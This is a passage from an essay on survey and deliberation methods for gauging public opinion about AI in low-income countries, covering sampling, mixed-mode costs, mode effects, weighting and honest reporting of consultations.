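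Moderators had little influence on opinions in Tanzania. In an earlier experiment in São Tomé and Príncipe, discussion leaders largely determined the outcome, but they were apparently free to argue for their own views. The Tanzanian moderators were told to keep their opinions to themselves and encourage others to speak. Organisers still shouldn't rely on written summaries of a discussion. In one set of summaries from Tanzania, groups whose moderator favoured a policy seemed less favourable to it than they did in their members' own answers.

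Fishkin co-authored all of these studies and holds the trademark on Deliberative Polling. A replication by researchers with no stake in the method would be useful.

### The 2021 Global Assembly

The African polls took place within one district, city or country. The Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis tried to hold a single deliberation for the whole world. democracy.community's *Global citizens assemblies* lists four steps for choosing its members:

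1. A lottery picked locations around the world.
2. The organisers found a "community host", usually a local organisation, near each location.
3. The hosts recruited possible participants.
4. The organisers chose the final members from these candidates, aiming for a group of 100 that matched the world's population.

This procedure doesn't require a list of the world's people or an online panel, so it can reach someone who has never used the internet. The hosts could then supply a connection and help with interpretation. But if a host approached only people it already worked with, the lottery randomized only the location.

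According to process plans published by the Global Assembly, 98 members met online for 68 hours over 20 sessions between October and December 2021, supported by a team of more than 50 people. Even if the team had worked only during the sessions, it would have spent about 35 staff hours per member, not counting the hosts' time. By comparison, a phone interview in the Nigerian budget takes an interviewer 1 to 2.5 hours.

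In return for that effort, members had far more time to learn and argue than participants in a two-day poll. They wrote a declaration, which the assembly presented at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. One member, Mulki Devi, a farmer from Bihar in India, spoke there. In a speech quoted by Global Assembly (2022), she said heat and changing rainfall were ruining crops and driving farmers to financial despair, and argued that those who suffer most should have a place in the decisions.

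In *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) evaluated the assembly's design, its members' experience and its impact. They identified challenges including logistical difficulties and problems with representation and diversity, according to People Powered's summary, *Evaluation of the Global Assembly*. They also saw a need for stronger links to policymaking institutions.

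Working through interpreters makes it harder for members to take part equally. Someone who hears each point several seconds late may find that the discussion has moved on before they can reply. An interpreter who falls behind will shorten what people say, and may leave out their reasons and keep only the conclusion. When the interpreter is also the host who recruited the member, the member may hesitate to say anything the host would dislike. Organisers can measure some of these effects by timing each speaker and comparing the totals by language. They can also have a second bilingual person listen to a sample of recordings and note what the interpreter left out.

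Each of the assembly's 100 members stands for about 80 million people. In a simple lottery of this size, a country with 1% of the world's population, such as Germany, has a 37% chance of getting no member. The assembly could include farmers from several continents, but it couldn't show what share of the world's farmers agreed with them.

### Deliberations and dialogues on AI

In October 2020, Missions Publiques, a European agency for public participation, brought together about 5,500 people in 70 countries to discuss the future of the internet, with sessions on AI. An account on Participedia, a public database of such projects, suggests that the agency made more effort than most to include people without internet access. National partners recruited through social media, by letter and by approaching people on the street, and had to consider how much internet access people had. Some groups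 met in person and others online because of the pandemic. Each session opened with a local-language film that included interviews with experts and ordinary citizens.

Participation was still uneven. About two-thirds of participants were under 35, and educated people were over-represented. Asian and Pacific states have well over half of the world's people but supplied 19% of the participants, and this gap alone limits the GRI by region to roughly 0.6. In multilingual countries other than Canada, partners often held the event only in the dominant language, so some people who could follow the film in a local language may not have been able to join the discussion after it.

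Participants also made fewer contributions on AI than on easier topics, and felt they didn't know enough about it to comment. Concrete situations might have helped them. Google and Facebook sat on the advisory board that chose the key topics, so an outsider should check whether any awkward questions were missing.

Meta's Community Forums, which it runs with Stanford, use many of the same elements as the African polls, including small groups and questions before and after, but participants meet online. Meta offers help with access, so an offline person could in principle take part. To show that any did, Meta would have to publish how many participants had not been using the internet when the polling firms contacted them. The 2023 forum is not encouraging, because most participants had already used ChatGPT, less than a year after its release.

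**UNDP.** UNDP runs a network of "Accelerator Labs", small teams that test new approaches to development. *What do we learn when we listen to the Global Majority* (Boy, 2025) collects what lab staff in 16 countries heard about AI through consultations, surveys and other local work. In Guinea, people with few digital skills described using AI assistants as "talking to robots" and feared not knowing who controlled them. Small shop owners in Ecuador saw AI as fairly irrelevant to their lives. Across the labs, women worried more than men that someone would use their pictures to make deepfakes.

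These are useful leads for a questionnaire, but they are second-hand. Boy calls them "signals rather than representative views". A survey in Trinidad and Tobago found that 46% would trust AI with decisions that could affect human lives and 42% would not, but with only 211 participants, the 4-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points. Other labs drew partly on contacts in government, business and civil society, whose opinions may differ from those of the public. In Tanzania, Sandefur and colleagues asked 124 officials, academics and other professionals eight of their questions, and the control group of professionals differed significantly from the control group of citizens on five.

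### Can a small group speak for a country?

Small deliberative assemblies have too few participants to represent a nation. With 100 participants, the margin of error is about 10 points, so a result of 55% could easily come from a population in which most people disagree. Chirawurah and colleagues also argue that groups the size of a jury are too small for anyone to check whether they are representative or whether their opinions really changed. Their own poll of 208 people has a margin of about 7 points, and the Tanzanian event has one of about 5, before allowing for clustering.

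Participants also stop being typical once they have spent two days learning about a subject, and a larger sample doesn't solve this. Fishkin and his colleagues accept this because they want to know what the public would think under good conditions. An AI company has to decide whether it wants to know the same thing. Most people who use a chatbot will never have discussed its rules with experts, and they may object to a rule that an informed group accepted.

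The usual defence of small groups is that they supply reasons, which a survey with fixed answers can't do. The numbers support this. If one person in 20 has a particular worry and would mention it when asked, a random group of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one such person. But the group would be too small to estimate reliably whether the true share was 2% or 10%.

In Butaleja, a survey alone would have found that 60% of people wanted flood warnings by text message, and officials might have built a system that failed during power cuts. The discussions revealed this problem, but they couldn't show how many people elsewhere in Uganda had the same trouble with their phones. To find that out, organisers would have to ask a larger sample of people about it.

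## Combining modes within a budget and stating what the result shows

An organiser who wants a figure for a whole country can question people online where possible, phone those who are offline but have a phone, and visit the rest at home. This is cheaper than visiting everyone, but the organiser has to decide how many people to interview in each group.

### Dividing the population by mode

In low-income countries, 32% of people use the internet and 57% own a mobile phone, according to the ITU estimates in IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026). If every internet user owns a phone, organisers can reach 32% of people online and another 25% only by phone, and would have to visit the remaining 43%. For Africa as a whole, ITU's 2025 figures, reported by Engineering News (2026), give a similar phone-only group of 30%.

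These shares are rough because ITU counts phone ownership among people aged ten and over, but internet use among everyone. About three in ten people in low-income countries are under ten. If none of them use the internet, about 46% of people aged ten and over are online, and the phone-only group shrinks from 25% to 11%. Some internet users also go online with a borrowed phone or a shared computer. If organisers put 14% of the population in the wrong group, and the two groups' answers differ by 10 points, the national result will be off by 1.4 points. Organisers should use figures for adults from a recent household survey if there is one.

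Internet users who can't read the questionnaire also need a call or a visit. Interviewers can reach some people without phones by asking whoever answers to pass the phone on. *Computer-Assisted Mobile Phone Interviews in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Greenleaf, Diakabana and Lau, 2026) reviews 38 articles on phone surveys, including a few in which interviewers tried this. Interviewers who asked for a household member without a phone got a response in 25% of cases. In India, those who asked for someone of the opposite gender succeeded in 7% to 11% of cases.

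### How many interviews each group should get

Statisticians usually divide interviews between groups with a rule named after Jerzy Neyman:

Interviews in a group ∝ W × S / √c

Here W is the group's share of the population, S is the standard deviation of its answers, and c is the cost of one more interview. For a yes-or-no question, S is 0.5 if the group is evenly split and 0.3 if 90% agree, so S matters little unless opinion is lopsided.

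The rule comes from spending each dollar where it most reduces the variance of the national result. A group with n interviews adds W²S²/n to that variance. One more interview reduces this by about W²S²/n², or W²S²/(n²c) per dollar. If the reduction per dollar differs between two groups, organisers can improve the result by moving money to the group where it is higher. The best division of the budget therefore makes it equal in every group, and solving for n gives the rule.

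The cost per interview should exclude fixed costs. In the Nigerian phone budget, each interview cost about $9 on top of translation and set-up. More than half of phone owners in this example are online, so interviewers have to screen them out, which raises the cost to about $15. A home interview cost $30 when ten people were interviewed per area, and this example adds $5 for finding people who have neither a phone nor internet access. The $5 cost of a web interview is an assumption.

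Home interviews also have a design effect of 1.45 because neighbours tend to give similar answers, so their S is about 1.2 times as large. With $20,000 for interviews and evenly split opinion, the rule gives approximately:

| Mode | Share of population | Cost per extra interview | Interviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 32% | $5 | 600 | $3,000 |
| Phone | 25% | $15 | 270 | $4,050 |
| Home visit | 43% | $35 | 370 | $12,950 |
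| All | 100% | | 1,240 | $20,000 |

The national result has a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the organisers divided interviews in proportion to each group's share of the population, they could afford 980 and the margin would be 3.4 points. Kadane notes in *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata* that small departures from the best division generally reduce precision only slightly, so organisers don't need exact prices to use the rule.

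That is fortunate, because published cost ratios vary widely. *What Do We Really Know about Phone Surveying*, from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), cites one study in which in-person interviews cost 1.6 times as much as phone interviews with the same number of questions. *Survey Mode Effects on Financial and Livelihood Outcomes* (Collins, Glazerman and Wuyts, 2025) puts the ratio at about three in Uganda. *Phone-based monitoring to evaluate health policy and program implementation in Kenya* reports a ratio of at least ten, with a household phone interview costing $16.86. The review *Performance and Resource Requirements* includes a study of rural American Indian and Alaska Native people in which in-person interviews were better value, because so few people responded by phone. At ten times the phone price, a home interview in the example would cost $150, so the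 same $20,000 would pay for about 105 home interviews and the margin of error would rise to 5.6 points.

Kadane suggests that organisers can start before knowing the true prices if they order the interviews so that they have a good mix whenever they run out of money. In this example, they could work in batches of 60 web, 27 phone and 37 home interviews, each batch costing about $2,000. If the interviews cost twice as much as expected, they stop after five batches instead of ten, and the proportions are still right. They must not decide when to stop by looking at the answers.

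### When the smaller mixed study is more accurate

A fair comparison also counts the cost of setting up two more modes. At $6,000 each for training, management and checks, as in the phone budget, the mixed study costs $32,000. An online-only study could spend all of this on interviews. (Both studies also pay for translation and the web questionnaire.)

| | Mixed study | Online-only study |
|---|---|---|
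| Interviews | 1,240 | 6,400 |
| Effective sample size | About 890 | 6,400, internet users only |
| Margin of error | 3.3 points | 1.2 points |
| Coverage bias if offline people differ by 20 points | None, if the interviews reach everyone | 13.6 points |

In the earlier example, where 60% of online people and 40% of offline people support a proposal, the online-only study would report about 60%, plus or minus 1.2 points, although true support is 46.4%. The mixed study would come within 3.3 points of true support 95% of the time. The comparison favors the online-only study because it assumes 6,400 respondents, and a panel in a low-income country may not have that many members.

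To compare the studies when the difference is smaller, combine chance and bias:

Typical error = √(standard error² + bias²)

The standard error is about half the margin of error, or 1.7 points for the mixed study and 0.6 for the online-only one. The mixed study is more accurate on average if online and offline people differ by more than 2.3 points. That threshold depends on the budget and the country:

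| Situation | Difference above which the mixed study is more accurate |
|---|---|
| $32,000 budget | 2.3 points |
| Home interviews cost $150 each | 4.1 points |
| Interviewers shift answers by 5 points | 5.5 points |
| $15,000 budget | 6.2 points |
| 7% offline, reached by phone at $100 an interview | 8.5 points |

With a budget of only $15,000, set-up leaves $3,000 for interviews. The online-only study is also better if the organisers only want to know what internet users think, because it interviews more than ten times as many of them.

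Organisers should spread the web interviews across the country instead of limiting them to the areas interviewers visit. *Sample Designs and Estimators for Multimode Surveys With Face-to-Face Data Collection* (Brick and DeMatteis, 2023) gives an example with 7,000 web and 3,000 home interviews. If all of them are in the same 200 areas, the effective sample size is about 3,500. If the web interviews are in 700 areas and the home interviews are in 200 of those, it rises to about 5,200.

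Brick and DeMatteis get an effective sample size of 8,770 by adding a separate national web sample. That figure is slightly too high, since the effective sizes of the two parts add up to only about 8,400. More importantly, the web-only part is unbiased only if people who don't answer online would have given the same answers as those who do, which an AI consultation can't assume.

### Answering a person instead of a screen

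In a mixed-mode study, online and offline respondents may give different answers partly because they were asked in different ways. For instance, someone on the phone can't look back at the options and may want to please the interviewer. The part of a difference that comes from how people were asked is called a mode effect.

Castaing, Contreras and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Survey Mode on Data Quality*, gave phones to 937 households in rural Nigeria and arranged to interview them both by phone and in person, a few days apart and in random order. Both interviews used the same questions, which covered 20 outcomes, including health, work and food security. The phone result typically differed from the in-person result by 17% to 18%, and in one case by 63%. These are relative differences, so if 40% said yes in person, the phone figure would typically be about 47% or 33%. The phone figure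 was higher for 70% of outcomes.

On the phone, people were more likely to agree, say yes, choose extreme answers and give round numbers. Mode effects were more common for questions with more answer options and less common among people with more education. Castaing and colleagues think people paid less attention on the phone. The researchers had no independent record of the truth, so they couldn't tell which mode was more accurate.

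They also measured the error from leaving out people without phones. It was significant for about half the outcomes, often smaller than the mode effect, and usually in the opposite direction. The two errors could therefore cancel out, so that a phone survey matched an in-person one, and organisers who checked only the total difference would miss both.

Long lists seem especially risky on the phone. In urban Ethiopia, Abate, de Brauw and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned households to a phone or in-person interview about what they consumed. Reported consumption was 23% lower in the phone interviews, which doubled the estimated poverty rate. Phone respondents reported fewer foods towards the end of a list of 118, but in-person respondents did not.

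However, not every experiment finds large effects. Baseler, Chen and Ginn randomly assigned small business owners in Uganda to phone or in-person interviews and found few differences. Whether the owners already knew the interviewer mattered more, because they gave more socially acceptable answers to new interviewers. IPA's *What does the evidence say about mode effects on data quality?* (2021) found some evidence that people give more socially acceptable answers by phone than in person, but describes the evidence from low- and middle-income countries as limited.

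All of these studies compare two kinds of interviewer-led survey, mostly about facts. A consultation that combines web and phone adds another difference, because some people answer on a screen and others speak to a person. Opinions about AI may also be easier to sway than a count of last week's meals. Organisers can reduce differences in answers between modes by using the same short questions with two named options in every mode. If people say yes more often on the phone, "Should the program give advice or send her to a health worker?" is safer than a yes-or-no question.

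*Investigating Mode Effects in Interviewer Variances Using Two Representative Multi-mode Surveys* (2024) warns that in-person interviews may have less bias but vary more between interviewers. Each interviewer's participants form a cluster, like neighbours in a village. If eight people conduct the 370 home interviews and ρ is 0.02, the design effect from interviewers alone is about 1.9. With 16 interviewers, it falls to 1.4.

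### Using an overlap group

Organisers can separate the effect of the mode from real differences between people by questioning some online participants in two modes. Suppose 58% of online participants agree with a statement on the web, and 46% of offline participants agree by phone. The organisers then phone a random group of the online participants, and 64% of them agree.

Mode effect = 64 − 58 = 6 points

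Difference between online and offline people = 64 − 46 = 18 points

The original comparison showed a difference of only 12 points because phone calls raised agreement among offline people. Subtracting the mode effect reduces the offline figure from 46% to 40%. If 68% of the country is offline and home visits have the same effect as calls, the national result falls from 49.8% to 45.8%.

Organisers can randomly assign 600 people with internet access to web or phone, which gives a margin of error of 8 points on the mode effect. If they instead question 300 people in both modes and a fifth of them change their answers, the margin is about 5 points. This costs less, but people may remember their first answers, so half should start on the web and half by phone.

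If the estimated mode effect has a margin of error of 5 points, correcting for it adds 3.4 points of uncertainty to a national result in which 68% of the weight comes from offline people. Including sampling error, the total margin is about 4.7 points. Correcting for an effect of 6 points is worth that loss of precision. If the estimated effect is only 1 point, the correction would probably add more error than it removes, so the organisers should report the estimate but not correct for it.

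This method assumes that using the phone affects online and offline people's answers equally. Castaing and colleagues' results on education suggest that it affects offline people's answers more, so the correction may be too small. Organisers can directly test how moving from phone to home visit affects answers by lending phones to some of the people they visit. In the Nigerian experiment, giving people phones did not influence their answers. Gourlay and colleagues name methods for correcting mode effects after the survey as one of the priorities for future research, so organisers should publish the result both with and without the correction.

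Organisers also have to choose which mode counts as the standard. In this example, correcting all responses to the web standard gives 45.8% agreement, while correcting them to the phone standard would give 51.8%. Without independent evidence of which mode is more accurate, organisers can't claim that either a majority or a minority agrees.

### Weighting the combined sample

Each person should belong to only one mode group, or those whom organisers could have reached in several ways will count too much. Interviewers and web forms should therefore ask everyone the same questions about recent internet use and phone ownership. The analysts can then:

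1. **Restore the group shares.** The home interviews cover 43% of the population but make up 30% of the sample, while the web interviews cover 32% and make up 48%. Each home interview therefore counts about 2.2 times as much as a web interview.
2. **Match other traits.** Analysts adjust the weights to fit the population on one trait, such as education, then on the next, and repeat until all of them fit. This is called raking. They should do it within each mode where there are enough interviews, so that educated people on the web don't stand in for educated people without a phone.
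3. **Limit extreme weights and report the loss of precision.** Capping them leaves some bias but makes the result steadier.

Matching a sample to the population on gender and age alone isn't enough. Suppose half the population has little schooling, and 30% of this group and 60% of everyone else support a proposal. True support is 45%. A sample in which only 10% have little schooling would show 57%, even if its gender and age mix were exactly right. In Nigeria, people with primary schooling or less made up 65% of the population but 14% of one phone sample, so each of them would have to be counted more than four times to match their share of the population.

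Weighting a phone survey by education doesn't always bring its results in line with a face-to-face survey either. Greenleaf and colleagues describe a phone survey of women in Burkina Faso, weighted by age, area of residence and education, in which 39% reported using modern contraception. The figure was 26% in a face-to-face survey at about the same time. Some of this gap may be a mode effect, because women may have overreported contraceptive use by phone. In Bangladesh, weighting corrected the make-up of a phone survey's sample, but most of the results still differed from those of a face-to-face survey. Weighted phone surveys in Myanmar and urban Brazil did match their face-to-face counterparts on key outcomes.

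For an AI consultation, analysts need at least these additional benchmarks:

| Trait | What to ask every participant | Where to find population figures | Common problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Main language at home, and best language for discussing right and wrong | Census, or the language used in a large in-person survey | Some censuses don't ask about language |
| Education | Highest level completed, with "none" as a separate answer | Census or household survey | "Primary or less" hides people with no schooling |
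| Connectivity | Internet use in the past three months, and phone ownership | Household survey, or ITU estimates | Figures cover different ages or years |
| Reading | Whether the person can read a short sentence | Household survey with a reading test | People may overstate how well they read |

### A checklist for reporting and judging a consultation

Organisers often leave out details that readers need. Greenleaf and colleagues found that researchers calculated response rates in so many different ways that the rates were hard to compare. They recommend using the American Association for Public Opinion Research's standard definitions.

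The table lists what a consultation should publish and applies the list to Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project's recurring online survey.

| Item | What to publish | Global Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | Country, age range and whether it includes people who are offline | "The globe" |
| Selection | The list or panel, how people got onto it, and the response rate | Members of the Prolific panel, with regional quotas |
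| Languages | Those offered, and the number of interviews in each | Seven offered, according to Banks, who doesn't name them |
| Modes | Number of interviews in each, and any estimate of mode effects | Web only |
| Excluded groups | Who could not take part, and their share of the population | At least the 24% of people who are offline |
| Precision | Effective sample size and the traits used to calculate it | 189 on average for country, gender and age; about 96 for country and urban or rural residence |
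| Weighting | Traits, sources of population figures and any limit on weights | Not given in the summary of the 2025 index |
| "Don't know" | A separate percentage for each question and major group | Not given in the summary of the 2025 index |

The missing "don't know" answers make some results hard to interpret. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that 53% of participants think AI will improve their community's well-being and 23% think it will worsen it. The other 24% may expect no change or have no opinion.

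The descriptions of the sample also conflict. CIP told a blog reader who couldn't find the methods that it used a "stratified representative sample" of 1,000 people from around 70 countries. Hadfield calls the same survey "online purposive sampling", meaning that organisers look for people who fit certain categories instead of selecting them at random. "Stratified" is fair because the survey has regional quotas, but "representative" is not, because few rural people take part and people without internet access can't.

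Organisers can choose their wording according to what the design supports:

| Wording | What it requires |
|---|---|
| "Participants in 60 countries" | People from 60 countries took part |
| "Internet users in Kenya" | A sample that covers Kenyan internet users, beyond those who join survey panels |
| "Nationally representative" | Every adult had a chance of selection, or the organisers state who did not and how many they are |
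| "Representative of the world" | The same, across countries that hold nearly all the world's people, with weights for their populations |

Calling a consultation "global" is acceptable if the word only means that people from many countries took part, but many readers will think the results represent the views of humanity. Instead of "58% of people trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives", the Collective Intelligence Project could write "Among members of an online survey panel in about 60 countries, 58% trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives."

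Some of the 2025 index's findings would probably hold with a better sample. In the index, 55% of respondents trust AI chatbots and about 34% trust AI companies, a difference of 21 points. If the panel is typical of internet users, offline people would have to trust companies more than chatbots by about 66 points for worldwide trust in the two to be equal. The organisers can therefore be fairly confident that people trust chatbots more than the companies that make them, but much less confident about the 55% and 34%.
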